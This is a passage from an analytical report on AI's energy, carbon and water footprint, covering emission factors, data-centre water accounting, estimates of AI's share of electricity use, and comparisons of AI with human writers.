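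A **long-run marginal factor** also accounts for the plants that companies build or keep open because demand has grown. If half the extra electricity on the same grid eventually comes from new wind farms and half from new gas plants, the long-run factor is 225 g. This factor suits a decision to build a data centre that will run for decades, whereas the short-run factor suits a decision to send one more prompt now. But the long-run factor depends on a forecast of what others will build, and one competent forecaster's estimate can easily be twice another's.

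In Louisiana, the utility Entergy is pursuing seven new gas units, totalling over 5,200 megawatts, to serve Meta's data centres, according to Harder. A location-based factor would spread their emissions over every household and business on that grid. A market-based factor would leave them out of Meta's accounts if Meta bought enough certificates. Only a long-run marginal factor would assign the emissions to the data centres that the units were built to serve.

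On-site gas plants make the grid average even less relevant. If a data centre gets all its power from on-site turbines, the emissions factor for every kilowatt-hour is that of the turbines, however clean the surrounding grid is. If the data-centre company runs the turbines, their emissions also count as Scope 1 rather than Scope 2, so clean-power certificates cannot reduce them, and a comparison of Scope 2 figures like the one above would leave them out.

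Developers are planning on-site gas plants for data centres because they can get them running sooner than a grid connection. EconoTimes' *BNEF Tracks 181 GW of Proposed Gas-Fired Capacity Alongside Data Centers* (2026) reports that 165 of the 181 gigawatts are for American projects. BloombergNEF's *Powering the Data Center Boom* (2026), a study that Bloomberg Philanthropies commissioned from the energy research firm, estimates that the on-site gas plants announced for American data centres would emit 345 million tonnes of CO2e a year if developers built and ran them all. That is seven times the location-based electricity emissions of Google, Microsoft and Amazon combined.

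BloombergNEF also describes the boost to emissions as equal to 10% of the American power sector's 2025 emissions. That must measure something other than the 345 million tonnes, which would be nearly a quarter of the roughly 1.5 billion tonnes the sector emits a year. The 10% is probably the extra pollution compared with running the same data centres on grid electricity. If so, with a grid average of 345 g per kWh, the on-site plants would emit around 600 g per kWh, so the 640 g in the worked example is a reasonable figure for them.

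The Environmental Integrity Project, an American campaign group, made a separate estimate from announced projects and found that emissions from US data center power plants could rival Australia's (Wittenberg, 2026). Both estimates are upper limits, because developers announce many plants that they never build. BloombergNEF's more lasting worry is that companies may keep running the plants they do build. Many are meant to run only until a grid connection arrives, but once a company has paid for a gas plant, it may be cheaper to keep using it.

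## Counting water

Power stations usually use much more water than the cooling equipment at the data centres they supply. Li and colleagues included power-station water in their estimate of half a litre for 10 to 50 GPT-3 replies, but Google left it out of its estimate of 0.26 mL per Gemini prompt. Some published figures are even further apart because "using" water can mean withdrawing it from a source or consuming it, mostly by evaporation, and the two amounts differ more than tenfold.

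### Withdrawal and consumption

**Water withdrawal** is all the water taken from a river, an aquifer or a public supply. **Water consumption** is the part that is not returned, mostly because it evaporates. Many power stations cool their equipment with river water and return nearly all of it slightly warmer, so they withdraw far more than they consume. For an average kilowatt-hour of US electricity, Li and colleagues use figures of 43.8 litres withdrawn and 3.1 litres consumed.

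Authors often confuse water withdrawal with water consumption. Li and colleagues projected that AI worldwide would withdraw 4.2 to 6.6 billion cubic metres of water in 2027 and consume 0.38 to 0.60 billion. *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree* gives the larger range as AI's "water footprint", a term that Li and colleagues normally reserve for consumption. *Expert Assessment* (2025), on the environmental risks of AI, correctly calls that range withdrawal but compares it with Denmark's yearly consumption.

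Water usage effectiveness (WUE) can also be based on either withdrawal or consumption. Google's figure of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour counts consumption, which is 80% of what its data centres withdraw. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory's *2024 United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Shehabi, Smith and colleagues, 2024), the standard source, estimates an American average of 0.36 litres, about a third of Google's figure.

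Chip factories use water too, mainly for rinsing. The Environmental Law Institute's *AI's Cooling Problem* puts it at 2.1 to 2.6 gallons (8 to 10 litres) per chip. A server contains many chips, and AI chips are unusually large, so the total per server is unknown. If it were 10,000 litres, and the server handled 100 million queries before it was scrapped, manufacturing would add 0.1 mL to each query. Li and colleagues suspect the real amount is significant.

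### Cooling with water or with electricity

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat. Air or liquid carries the heat away from the chips without evaporating any water, and the building then has to release it outdoors. In a cooling tower, some of the warm water evaporates and takes the heat with it, while the rest recirculates. Minerals build up in the remaining water, so the operator has to drain and replace it after three to ten cycles. A dry cooler works like a car radiator, with fans and no evaporation, but on hot days it has to be supplemented with electric chillers.

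Companies often advertise "closed-loop" liquid cooling as a way to save water. The closed loop carries heat away from the chips, and whether the site saves water depends on how it then gets rid of that heat. EPRI, an American research institute for the electricity industry, estimates that a 150-megawatt data centre would use 970 million gallons a year with conventional water-cooled chillers and 69 million with liquid cooling and dry coolers.

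The extra electricity for dry cooling uses water at the power station. Dry cooling therefore reduces total water consumption only if

**extra electricity per kWh of computing × power-station water factor < on-site water saved per kWh of computing**

Shehabi and colleagues estimate that power stations consume 4.52 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour (kWh) that American data centres use. At that rate, if Google stopped using the 1.15 litres it consumes on site per kWh of computing, it would save water overall as long as the change added less than 0.25 kWh of electricity per kWh of computing (1.15 ÷ 4.52). Its PUE, now 1.09, would have to stay below about 1.34. The limit on added electricity would be 0.89 kWh with Li and colleagues' factor for Texas, where power stations consume little water, and 0.12 kWh with their factor for Washington State.

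*The Power and Water Demand of Data Centers* (Ren, 2026), a presentation to Vermont legislators, quotes an industry claim that water cooling can cut electricity demand by 25 to 35%. Losing a saving that large all year would raise Google's PUE above 1.34. But dry coolers use little extra electricity in cool weather, so the average increase over a year is probably smaller, and dry cooling probably saves water in most places. However, it needs the most electricity on hot afternoons, when the grid has the least spare capacity.

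### Google's five drops

Elsworth and colleagues calculate water from the energy that reaches the computers, so they first subtract the building's overhead:

(0.24 Wh − 0.02 Wh) × 1.15 mL per Wh = 0.25 mL

The published 0.26 mL differs only because it was calculated from unrounded energy figures. (A litre per kilowatt-hour is the same as a millilitre per watt-hour.) The figure of 1.15 litres per kilowatt-hour looks about right. The Southern Alliance for Clean Energy, an American advocacy group, divides Google's total water consumption by its total electricity use and gets 248 gallons per megawatt-hour. That is 0.94 litres per kilowatt-hour, or about 1.02 litres for each kilowatt-hour that reaches the computers.

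Calculations of power-station water usually start from an estimate by Shehabi and colleagues. They put the water consumed in generating electricity for American data centres in 2023 at 211 billion gallons (nearly 800 billion litres) for 176 billion kilowatt-hours, which gives the 4.52 litres per kilowatt-hour used above. The table applies that factor and some others to the 0.24 Wh, which includes overhead.

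| Power-station factor | Litres per kWh | Power-station water | Total per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left out, as Google does | | | 0.26 mL |
| Texas (Li and colleagues) | 1.29 | 0.31 mL | 0.57 mL |
| US average (Li and colleagues) | 3.14 | 0.75 mL | 1.01 mL |
| Meta's data centres worldwide, 2023 | 3.70 | 0.89 mL | 1.15 mL |
| US data centres (Shehabi and colleagues) | 4.52 | 1.08 mL | 1.34 mL |
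| Washington State (Li and colleagues) | 9.50 | 2.28 mL | 2.54 mL |

Using the Berkeley factor raises the five drops to about 27. None of these factors fits Google exactly, because its data centres are spread over several continents.

Shaolei Ren of the University of California, Riverside, one of Li's co-authors, objected that Google had left out most of the water and then compared the remainder with his own total. Elsworth and colleagues describe 0.26 mL as "orders of magnitude less" than earlier estimates of 45 to 50 mL. The 50 mL figure, about 190 times Google's, is the top of Li and colleagues' range when water used by power stations is included. Li and colleagues' American average for on-site water alone is 2.2 mL, about eight times Google's figure.

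Google responds that it reports the water it can control. In Latitude Media's *Data centers' hidden water footprint is linked to the grid*, Ben Townsend, Google's head of infrastructure and sustainability, said the company focuses on direct use, where it has "operational control", and reduces the rest by buying carbon-free energy. Control is a weak reason for leaving out the water used by power stations, because Google doesn't control their emissions either, yet it includes them in its carbon figure for the same prompt. Buying clean energy is a better argument, since wind and solar farms need almost no water. But nuclear plants and hydroelectric dams also count as carbon-free, and both can consume a lot of water.

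### Half a litre for 10 to 50 replies

For GPT-3, Li and colleagues assume a request of up to 800 words, a reply of 150 to 300 words and 4 Wh of server energy. With Microsoft's average figures for its American data centres (a PUE of 1.17 and 0.55 litres per kilowatt-hour on site), the calculation is

4 Wh × (0.55 + 1.17 × 3.14) = 2.2 mL on site + 14.7 mL at power stations = 16.9 mL

At that rate half a litre covers about 30 replies. The "10 to 50" comes from repeating the sum for different places.

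| Location | On site | Power stations | Total per reply | Replies per half-litre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ireland | 0.1 mL | 7.0 mL | 7.1 mL | 70 |
| Texas | 1.0 mL | 6.6 mL | 7.6 mL | 66 |
| Virginia | 0.6 mL | 10.9 mL | 11.4 mL | 44 |
| Arizona | 6.5 mL | 23.4 mL | 29.9 mL | 17 |
| Washington State | 3.8 mL | 43.7 mL | 47.5 mL | 11 |

Washington ranks worst, although it is much wetter than Arizona, because it gets most of its electricity from hydropower and the method counts evaporation from reservoirs as part of the electricity's water use.

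The 4 Wh figure is the weakest input. It comes from a remark in OpenAI's GPT-3 paper that generating 100 pages of text takes about 0.4 kWh. Li and colleagues call the figure conservative and cite an estimate of 10 Wh for a much smaller model, Llama 3 70B, under strict limits on response time. Later tests on full servers suggest that 4 Wh is too high, and several estimates for chat queries in 2025 were close to 0.3 Wh. If the servers use 0.3 Wh per reply, the same formula gives 1.3 mL of water per reply, or about 400 replies per half litre.

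The old figure is therefore far too high for an ordinary chat message today, but it may be too low for a coding agent. Hausfather's average prompt to Claude Code used about 150 Wh, which implies more than half a litre of water per prompt.

### A thousandfold error in Chile

In *Empire of AI* (2025), a history of OpenAI, the journalist Karen Hao wrote that a data centre Google had planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the district's 88,000 residents. The writer Andy Masley noticed that this was impossible. Google's plan allowed for up to 169 litres a second, or 5.3 billion litres a year. If that were a thousand times the residents' consumption, each resident would use about a sixth of a litre a day for all purposes.

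Hao had read a figure for the district as litres when it was in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. She acknowledged and corrected the mistake. In the right units, the data centre's permitted maximum would have been roughly equal to the residents' total use. That is still a lot for one building, although the permitted maximum is not a forecast of actual use.

### Ten million acre-feet in seven states

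A more recent claim is harder to explain. In *American data centers in just seven states are reportedly using more water*, Amir (2026) wrote in TechRadar that the data centres "consume 10.4 million acre-feet of water". An acre-foot is about 326,000 gallons, so this is 3.4 trillion gallons, about fifteen times the 228 billion gallons that Shehabi and colleagues estimate for the whole country in 2023, on site and at power stations combined.

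In *Water Behind the Watts* (August 2026), Ceres, a non-profit that works with investors on sustainability, says that data centres in seven states "depend on" 3.4 trillion gallons of freshwater a year for their electricity. The states are Arizona, California, Georgia, Illinois, Ohio, Texas and Virginia, which together have about half of America's data centres. According to a summary by the Water Education Foundation, Bloomberg Law converted the figure to acre-feet and compared it with the 8 million acre-feet that California's towns and cities use.

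Trellis' *The hidden water liability of AI data centers* makes clear that Ceres was counting withdrawals. Its total is too large to be consumption. It averages 486 billion gallons per state for data centres alone, while Texas's gas, coal and nuclear plants consumed 116 billion gallons in 2024 for all their customers, according to a Sierra Club count reported in Axios' *Texas power plants use more water than data centers* (2026).

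Even for withdrawals, 3.4 trillion gallons is high. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) estimates that American data centres used 192 billion kilowatt-hours in 2024. If the seven states used half of that, the withdrawals come to about 134 litres per kilowatt-hour, three times the national average of 43.8.

Hydropower probably accounts for most of the difference. Only 194 of the more than 1,400 power plants in the study had reported their water use, according to Latitude Media, and Ceres filled the gaps with factors from the World Resources Institute. Li and colleagues point out that the institute's US average for withdrawals is as high as 386 litres per kilowatt-hour because it includes hydropower. Water that turns a turbine goes straight back into the river and can be counted again at the next dam downstream. California has the most hydropower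 of the seven states and contributes almost 1.4 trillion gallons, about 40% of the total.

Kirsten James of Ceres told Latitude Media that the analysis was imprecise but at least "directionally" useful. That is fair up to a point, since power stations use more water than data centres, and two thirds of the plants Ceres evaluated were in areas of medium-high to extremely high water stress. But the 10.4 million acre-feet should not be described as consumption or compared with the Berkeley total.

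### What a count of litres misses

Evaporating a litre of water matters more in Arizona than in Ohio. **Scarcity weighting** is meant to account for this by multiplying each litre by a factor based on local water scarcity, so a litre from a very dry river basin may count as ten or more. According to earlier research cited in *Beyond the Last Truffula Tree*, weighting more than doubles the water footprint of American data centres, to 1.29 billion cubic metres. The West and Southwest have about 20% of the servers but about 70% of the weighted footprint.

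Annual totals also don't show how much water a data centre uses on the hottest days. A data centre that uses 100 million gallons a year averages 0.27 million gallons a day, but it may use hardly any in winter and a million gallons on an August afternoon. The local utility has to build pipes and treatment works large enough to meet that peak. *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (2026) reports that large evaporatively cooled sites can exceed a million gallons on a peak day and that some planned ones may reach 8 million. It estimates that US data centres will need 697 to 1,451 million gallons a day of new water capacity through 2030.

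Shehabi and colleagues count evaporation from hydroelectric reservoirs as water consumed for electricity. Many of those reservoirs also store water for farms and cities or prevent floods, so some of the evaporation arguably belongs to those uses. A consequential account would exclude most reservoir evaporation, because the reservoir loses the same amount whether or not anyone sends another prompt. A background paper from the California State Assembly also warns about counting off-site water twice, once for the data centre and once for the power sector.

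The kind of water also matters. Some data centres cool with reclaimed water (treated sewage), which spares the drinking supply but may take water that a river downstream depended on. Most sites don't use reclaimed water. Water Foundation's *Water & Data Centers* reports that municipal systems supply 97% of data centres' water, and Li and colleagues cite one technology company (evidently Google) that drew nearly 80% of its cooling water from drinkable supplies.

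### Whether AI's water use is a serious problem

People who think the worry is overblown usually start with the national share. *The Data Center Water Problem Is Soluble* (2026), from ITIF, a pro-technology think tank in Washington, puts data centres' combined direct and indirect consumption at under 1% of the American total. It adds that the Berkeley estimate may be too high, because that estimate assumes all the electricity comes from the grid and ignores companies' contracts for wind and solar power. Alfalfa farmers in Arizona use about 423 billion gallons a year, nearly twice the Berkeley total for all US data centres.

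LAist's *Is Sam Altman right that almonds use more water than ChatGPT queries?* (2026) discusses Altman's comparison. By a common estimate, growing one almond takes about 4 litres of water, as much as 3,000 Gemini prompts use when water used by power stations is included.

The other side points to growth and location. The Water Foundation, which is sympathetic to local opponents of data centres, expects the centres' direct water consumption to rise from 17–19 billion gallons a year to 60–110 billion by 2030. It says two thirds of new construction since 2022 has been in areas of high water stress, and that residents can end up paying for the pipes.

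Indirect use is growing too. Three AI data centres planned for Michigan would consume 14 billion gallons of water a year off site, according to a University of Michigan estimate reported in *AI's Water Strain Includes Surging Demand From Electricity Use* (Woody and Chediak, 2026). That is about a fifteenth of what power stations consumed to supply all American data centres in 2023. Meta is the only one of the four largest data-centre companies to publish its indirect use. Its total consumption rose nearly 120% between 2021 and 2024, and 96% of it was indirect.

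The national argument is sound, and it should reassure anyone who feels guilty about the water behind a chatbot reply, but it doesn't show whether a town with a small water system can supply a data centre. The water used to grow alfalfa in Arizona has no effect on the capacity of a treatment plant in Georgia. Demand also varies widely between sites. The Pacific Institute (2026), a water research group, found that individual data centres withdraw between 270 gallons a day, about as much as a household, and 3.9 million, which can rival a small city's use. Residents need to know the site's peak-day demand and where its water will come from. Figures for the water used by a power station are of little use to them if the station draws on a different river.

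Better figures, or even cutting on-site water use to zero, may not end opposition to data centres. At a conference in June 2026, Microsoft's chief executive compared a modern data centre's water use with that of a single restaurant. Sameer Shah, in Water Alternatives' *Improving "water efficiency" of data centres is a red herring*, replies that such claims can mislead people about the water used elsewhere in the supply chain, and that objections about water often stand in for wider ones about who gains from AI and how it affects communities.

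## Estimating totals for data centres and AI's share of them

If people send chatbots a billion queries a day and each query uses 0.3 Wh, the queries use about 0.11 terawatt-hours (TWh) a year. A terawatt-hour is a billion kilowatt-hours. According to Smith and colleagues at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, American data centres used 192 TWh in 2024, about 1,750 times as much.

Multiplying queries by energy per query covers only the uses that an analyst has thought of. Analysts can instead start from the infrastructure, using chip shipments, a list of data centres, or utilities' electricity sales to data centres. This covers every use but gives little idea of what the machines were doing. The two approaches are often called "bottom-up" and "top-down", but analysts use the labels loosely. Berkeley's model, for example, starts from the infrastructure, but Berkeley calls it bottom-up because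 it adds up individual pieces of equipment.

Meter readings are the best evidence where they exist. Ireland's statistics office, which adds up readings from the country's data centres, found that the centres used 22% of Ireland's electricity in 2024. Most countries have no such total, so researchers have to estimate it.

### Where the rest of the electricity goes

The table shows how quickly other kinds of AI use overtake the billion chat queries. The numbers of videos and agent users are invented to illustrate scale.

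| Use | Assumed energy | TWh a year |
|---|---|---|
| A billion chat queries a day, at the median | 0.3 Wh each | 0.11 |
| The same queries, at the mean | 0.8 Wh each | 0.29 |
| A million five-second videos a day | 940 Wh each | 0.34 |
| One gigawatt of data centres at full power | | 8.8 |
| Ten million people who use coding agents as heavily as Hausfather | 1.1 MWh a year each | 11 |

The 0.8 Wh figure is the mean from Garland and Heneghan's simulation. The video figure comes from the *MIT Technology Review* reporters' 2025 test of an open model, and newer models may use more or less energy.

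Training and research account for a large part of the gap. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and training in 2024 and about $2 billion on running its models for users. Business use also contributes, because companies' software sends requests to models without anyone typing a question. Hausfather, in The Climate Brink, cites Anthropic's finding that 97% of the use of its developer interface now follows patterns dominated by automation.

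Much of the electricity data centres use is not for AI, because they also run email, video streaming, payments and company databases. Berkeley Lab estimates that data centres in the United States used 58 TWh in 2014, when AI servers were still rare. Hausfather writes that "AI data centers" may account for around 12% of American electricity by 2030, but this figure matches the Berkeley Lab forecast for all data centres.

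He thinks agents explain why AI can use so much electricity in total when a chat message uses so little. They probably explain a growing part of that gap in 2026, but they can't explain how it arose. Berkeley's 2024 report estimated that servers built for AI used about 40 TWh in 2023, when hardly anyone used agents. Most of that electricity must have gone on training, research, and less visible systems such as those that choose advertisements and recommend videos.

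### Three estimates of AI's share

Berkeley starts from shipments of servers and other equipment. Its researchers estimate how many machines are still in service and multiply that number by the electricity each type uses in a year. They then add the electricity used for cooling, which they estimate by simulating different buildings and climates. To separate AI from other computing, they count **accelerated servers**, which contain the specialised chips that AI relies on.

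The International Energy Agency (IEA) models the world's servers in a similar way, using shipments, typical power draw and building overhead. Its 2025 report *Energy and AI* estimated that data centres used 415 TWh worldwide in 2024. Accelerated servers used roughly 15% of that.

Alex de Vries-Gao, who published the 3 Wh estimate for ChatGPT as Alex de Vries, started further up the supply chain in a 2025 article in *Joule*. Nearly all leading AI chips need advanced packaging, which joins the processor to its memory, and the Taiwanese company TSMC does most of it. He estimated TSMC's packaging capacity, worked out how many AI chips it could have produced in 2023 and 2024, and multiplied that number by the power of the finished systems and an assumed rate of use.

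| Estimate | Covers | All data centres | AI hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Berkeley, 2024 edition | United States, 2023 | 176 TWh | about 40 TWh, without cooling |
| IEA | World, 2024 | 415 TWh | about 60 TWh |
| De Vries-Gao | World, chips made in 2023 and 2024 | not estimated | 46 to 82 TWh a year |

De Vries-Gao's range is 11 to 20% of the IEA's 2024 total of 415 TWh. He also estimated that AI hardware could draw up to 23 gigawatts by the end of 2025, including hardware produced that year. The IEA's total is equivalent to an average of 47 gigawatts, so AI's share would then be close to half. This is an upper estimate for the end of the year, so the average share over 2025 would be lower.

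The agreement is encouraging, though all three estimates depend on counts of much the same chips. They also measure AI hardware, which is an imperfect proxy because accelerated servers also run scientific simulations and some AI runs on ordinary processors. A share of 15 to 25% is reasonable for 2023 and 2024. The share is almost certainly higher now, because Berkeley attributes most recent growth to AI servers, but estimates for 2026 are much less settled.

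Data centres' total electricity use has kept rising. The latest worldwide increase was 17%, according to *Data centers' global power consumption jumps 17%* (Storrow, 2026). An increase of that size from the IEA's 2024 figure would give about 485 TWh. In the United States, data centres now use roughly 4.5% of all electricity, according to *US data centers' electricity use could double by 2030, DOE lab says* (Marshall, 2026).

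### The Harvard study of 403 data centres

None of these models shows where the electricity is used, which determines how much carbon it emits. A Harvard-led group tried to find out by studying individual buildings, and *Nature Sustainability* published the study in November 2026. *The Hidden Energy and Carbon Footprint of the Data Centers Powering AI* (Dominici, 2026) describes the results. *Assessing the Carbon Emissions and Energy Consumption of U.S. Hyperscale Data Centers* (Guidi, Dominici and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from June, sets out the method.

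The study covers **hyperscale** data centres, the very large ones that companies such as Google and Amazon run or rent. The researchers bought a list of 675 from a data provider and kept the 403 whose buildings they could identify and measure, checking them against satellite and aerial images. The Energy Mix's *Study Estimates Magnitude of U.S. Data Centre Pollution* (2026), an Associated Press story, calls them the 400 largest in the country, but the researchers did not choose them from the list by size.

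For each building they calculated

**annual electricity = electrical capacity × 8,760 hours × load factor**

The 403 buildings have an average capacity of 39.9 megawatts, or 16.1 gigawatts together, and would use 141 TWh a year at full power. The load factor is the average share of a building's capacity that it uses. A load factor of 0.58 gives the central estimate of 82 TWh, and factors from 0.48 to 0.70 give a range of 68 to 99 TWh. The data do not show which buildings ran AI, so none of these figures is an estimate of AI's electricity use.

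The load factor is the main uncertainty, and it explains a change between versions of the study. A February 2026 draft, *Assessing the Carbon Emissions of United States Hyperscale Data Centers*, used a factor of 0.663, taken from Berkeley's figures for how heavily servers are used. But builders size a data centre's electrical supply for the hottest day and leave room for more machines, so a building usually draws a smaller share of its capacity than its servers do. The lower factor in the later versions is therefore more realistic.

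#### A carbon figure that nearly halved

The researchers then divided each building's electricity use among power plants. The American grid consists of regions called balancing authorities, each of which matches supply and demand within its borders. If a plant generated 10% of a region's electricity, the researchers assigned it 10% of the electricity used by the region's data centres, along with the resulting emissions.

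| Version | Electricity | CO2 | CO2 per kWh | Compared with a US average of about 370 g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Draft, February 2026 | 94 TWh | over 52 million t | about 560 g | 52% above |
| Preprint, June 2026 | 82 TWh (68 to 99) | 45 million t (37 to 54) | 545 g | 48% above |
| Published, November 2026 | 82 TWh (68 to 99) | 25.7 million t (21 to 31) | about 314 g | about 15% below |

(The last two entries in the bottom row are simple division.)

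The electricity estimate did not change between June and November, but the carbon estimate fell by more than 40%. The share of data-centre demand in regions with dirtier electricity than the national average fell from about 90% to about 25%. The November figures therefore no longer support the earlier finding that data centres cluster on unusually dirty grids.

The most likely reason is the emission factor. The preprint labels its regional factors "combustion" rates. In the federal database it used, a combustion rate is emissions divided by only the electricity generated from burning fuel, which leaves out nuclear, hydro, wind and solar. Applying such a rate to all of a data centre's electricity treats every kilowatt-hour as if it came from burning fuel.

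The preprint's figure of 545 g is too high for its own fuel mix. Fossil fuels supplied 54% of the electricity, so they would have had to emit about 1,010 g per kilowatt-hour to produce that average. That is roughly what a coal plant emits, but gas supplied two and a half times as much electricity as coal. At about 1,000 g for coal and a little over 400 g for gas, the mix averages just over 300 g, close to the published result. The preprint also gives 440 g for data centres in Oregon, which is typical of a gas plant and far too high for a region with so much hydropower.

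The published figure of 25.7 million tonnes is clearly the one to use, but the older claim still circulates. Wood Mackenzie's *Decarbonising data centres* puts the carbon intensity of American data centres at 548 g per kilowatt-hour, 48% above the grid average. An earlier preprint from the Harvard group, *Environmental Burden of United States Data Centers in the Artificial Intelligence Era* (2024), covered 2,132 data centres and gave the same 48% excess.

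Even with the right factor, the result depends on how the method links plants to data centres. Virginia, Ohio and part of Illinois belong to one balancing authority, so data centres there get the same emission factor however close they are to a nuclear plant. The method also ignores power traded between regions, and it counts clean-power contracts only if generation and consumption can be shown to match in time. These choices are defensible for a location-based account, but the result doesn't show how building a data centre changes emissions, as Guidi and colleagues acknowledge. If gas plants emitting 450 g per kilowatt-hour had supplied all 82 TWh, the total would have been about 37 million tonnes.

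#### A British total that was about 100 times too low

Dividing a carbon total by the electricity behind it is a quick way to check whether the total is too high or too low. Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that AI computing in the country would emit at most 0.142 million tonnes in 2035. In *CO2 from UK data centres could be ‘hundreds of times’ higher*, Carbon Brief calculated that this meant less than 2 g per kilowatt-hour for the 11.2 gigawatts of AI data centres in that scenario. The government's 2030 target for the national grid is 50 g. The department later raised both ends of its range about a hundredfold, according to Computer Weekly.

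### Forecasts

In its latest reference forecast, Berkeley expects American data centres to use 649 TWh in 2030, more than three times their use in 2024. That would be 11.8% of the country's electricity, with scenarios ranging from 9.5 to 15.3%. The government's energy statistics agency, the EIA, expects far slower growth, with servers alone using 446 to 818 TWh in 2050. If servers account for two thirds of Berkeley's total, they would use about 430 TWh in 2030, twenty years earlier.

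BloombergNEF raised its forecast of American data-centre demand in 2035 from about 78 gigawatts in April 2025 to 106 in December and 194 in July 2026, about two and a half times the first figure (James, 2026, *Data centers forecast to use 20% of US power by 2035*). Because the revisions are so large, any single forecast for 2035 deserves little weight.

Some forecasts may well be too high. A developer who hasn't settled on a site may ask several utilities for a grid connection and then build only one data centre. In Ohio, the utility AEP had more than 30 gigawatts of requests in 2025. The total fell to about 13 gigawatts after the state approved a rule that makes large data centres pay for most of the capacity they ask for, even if they don't use it. Utilities also have little reason to play down demand, since regulators let them earn a return on their investment in new plants and power lines.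 Berkeley avoids duplicate requests by counting planned equipment purchases, though companies can cancel those too.

Sceptics also cite a failed forecast from 1999, when Peter Huber and Mark Mills predicted in *Forbes* that the digital economy would need half of America's electricity within a decade. Huber and Mills had put computing's share at 13%, but Berkeley researchers soon found that all office, telephone and network equipment used about 3%. Fifteen years after the article, data centres used about 1.5%.

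Efficiency gains held down data centres' energy use for years. The IEA estimates that the work done in the world's data centres rose 340% between 2015 and 2022, while their energy use rose only 20 to 70%. Part of that gain came from moving work from small, inefficient server rooms to large data centres, which companies can't repeat for work they have already moved. Eliminating Google's remaining energy overhead would save only about 8% of its electricity. Chips are still improving quickly. Hausfather cites a 150-fold increase since 2016 in the arithmetic an AI chip can do per joule, but AI use has grown even faster.

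Forecasters have also guessed too low. In 2016 Berkeley expected American data centres to use 73 TWh in 2020. By its later count they had already used 76 TWh in 2018, and they reached 176 TWh in 2023. The increase now also shows up in electricity statistics. Data centres accounted for about half of the growth in American electricity use in 2025, according to an IEA estimate reported in *Data Centers Drove Half Of All Growth In US Electricity Use*. In Oregon their share of electricity use rose from about 3% to about 23% in a decade, and they made up 96% of the growth in sales since 2020, according to Fortune's *Data centers went from about 3% of Oregon’s electricity use* (2026). Huber and Mills were wrong about how much electricity computers used at the time, as well as about the future. Today's forecasts start from much better evidence about present use, but they still depend on how many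 of the planned data centres companies build and how heavily they use them.

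## Comparing against a world without the AI use

Electricity totals show how much data centres use, but not how much lower emissions would be without AI. People who couldn't use AI would do something else, and that would have a footprint too. A consequential account therefore has to answer three questions:

1. What would the user have done instead?
2. How much more do people use AI when answers get cheaper?
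3. What does the AI's output change elsewhere in the economy?

In its simplest form the sum is

**net change = emissions from all the AI use − emissions from whatever it replaced + changes elsewhere**

with a marginal factor for the electricity.

The energy a chatbot reply adds depends on what the user would have done without it. If the reply takes 0.3 Wh and replaces a web search that also took 0.3 Wh (Google's figure from 2009), it adds nothing. If it replaces a drive to the library, it saves a lot of energy. If the user would have done nothing, all 0.3 Wh is extra.

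### Replacing a human writer

The best-known estimate of substitution comes from Tomlinson, Black and colleagues (2024), in *The carbon emissions of writing and illustrating are lower for AI*. They found that AI emits 130 to 1,500 times less CO2e than a person per page of text, and 310 to 2,900 times less per illustration. For an American writing a 250-word page, the calculation is:

1. The average American emits about 15 tonnes a year. Spread over all 8,760 hours, that is 1.7 kg an hour.
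2. A writer produces 300 words an hour (supposedly Mark Twain's rate), so the page takes 50 minutes.
3. Fifty minutes at 1.7 kg an hour comes to about 1,400 g.

For ChatGPT they took 0.38 g per query from an informal online estimate. They added 1.84 g for training, on the assumption that OpenAI retrained the model from scratch every month. The total is 2.2 g, about 640 times less than the writer's 1,400 g. (The paper puts this ratio at 1,100, which doesn't follow from its own figures.)

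The 1.7 kg an hour includes the writer's flights, home heating, food and share of public services. Nearly all of those emissions continue when ChatGPT writes the page, because the writer still eats and heats a home.

Critics quickly pointed this out. Sasha Luccioni of the AI company Hugging Face told VentureBeat that you can't attribute a person's whole footprint to their profession. In the International Society for Industrial Ecology's *Flawed 'LCA' study on AI gives false impression*, Stefan Pauliuk argues that a proper assessment would count only things like the writer's office space. He adds that people generate many AI drafts for each page they keep, and that the study doesn't fully count the AI's hardware.

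The objection about drafts matters least. By the study's figures, a user could generate a dozen drafts before the AI emitted the 27 g attributed to the writer's laptop over the 50 minutes. What is counted for the human matters far more. *MADP* (2026), a paper on automated invoice processing, counts 3.5 kg per office worker per day for commuting, heating, cooling and equipment. Assuming an eight-hour day, that is about 365 g for the same page.

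| What counts as the human's emissions | Per 250-word page | Compared with ChatGPT's 2.2 g |
|---|---|---|
| An American's whole footprint | 1,400 g | about 640 times as much |
| Commuting, office and equipment | about 365 g | about 165 times as much |
| An Indian's whole footprint | 180 g | about 80 times as much |
| A laptop | 27 g | about 12 times as much |
| Nothing, because the writer does other work in the time saved | 0 g | ChatGPT adds 2.2 g |

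(The ratios are simple division.)

Tomlinson later replied to the critics in a paper with Shaolei Ren, who had worked on the half-litre water estimate. Ren, Tomlinson and colleagues (2024), in *Reconciling the contrasting narratives on the environmental impact of large language models*, argue that because wages pay for a worker's whole life, environmental accounts should cover it as well. They also tried a narrower baseline that counts only emissions from electricity generation. On that baseline, writing a 500-word page emits 800 g if an American does it and 15 g if the open model Llama 3 70B does, a ratio of 53. For an Indian writer the ratio is 13.

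Their AI figure is probably much too high. They assume about 20 Wh per page, while Microsoft's method would give less than 1 Wh for a reply of that length from a larger model. Correcting the figure would favour the AI even more, but the comparison would still be flawed.

The argument about wages is a defensible, if unusual, way to divide existing emissions among the work people do. It cannot show that using AI reduces emissions, because the person still has a footprint when the employer stops paying for their time. Ren and colleagues themselves think a straightforward replacement of people by AI is unlikely, and the 2024 study says that it leaves out job losses and rebound effects. Emissions fall only if a physical activity stops, such as commuting or heating an office.

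Tomlinson accepts that the result depends on the comparison. "If you compare it to a word processor, it's a train wreck," he told UC Irvine (2023), but he thinks ChatGPT does the job of a human collaborator. The result also depends on the task. *(How) Do Large Language Models Understand High-Level Message Sequence Charts?* (2026) reports that its author's earlier research on software development found the opposite, with language models likely to emit about ten times more than manual work on comparable tasks.

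### Cheaper answers and more of them

If each query takes *e* watt-hours and people send *q* queries, the total energy is

**E = e × q**

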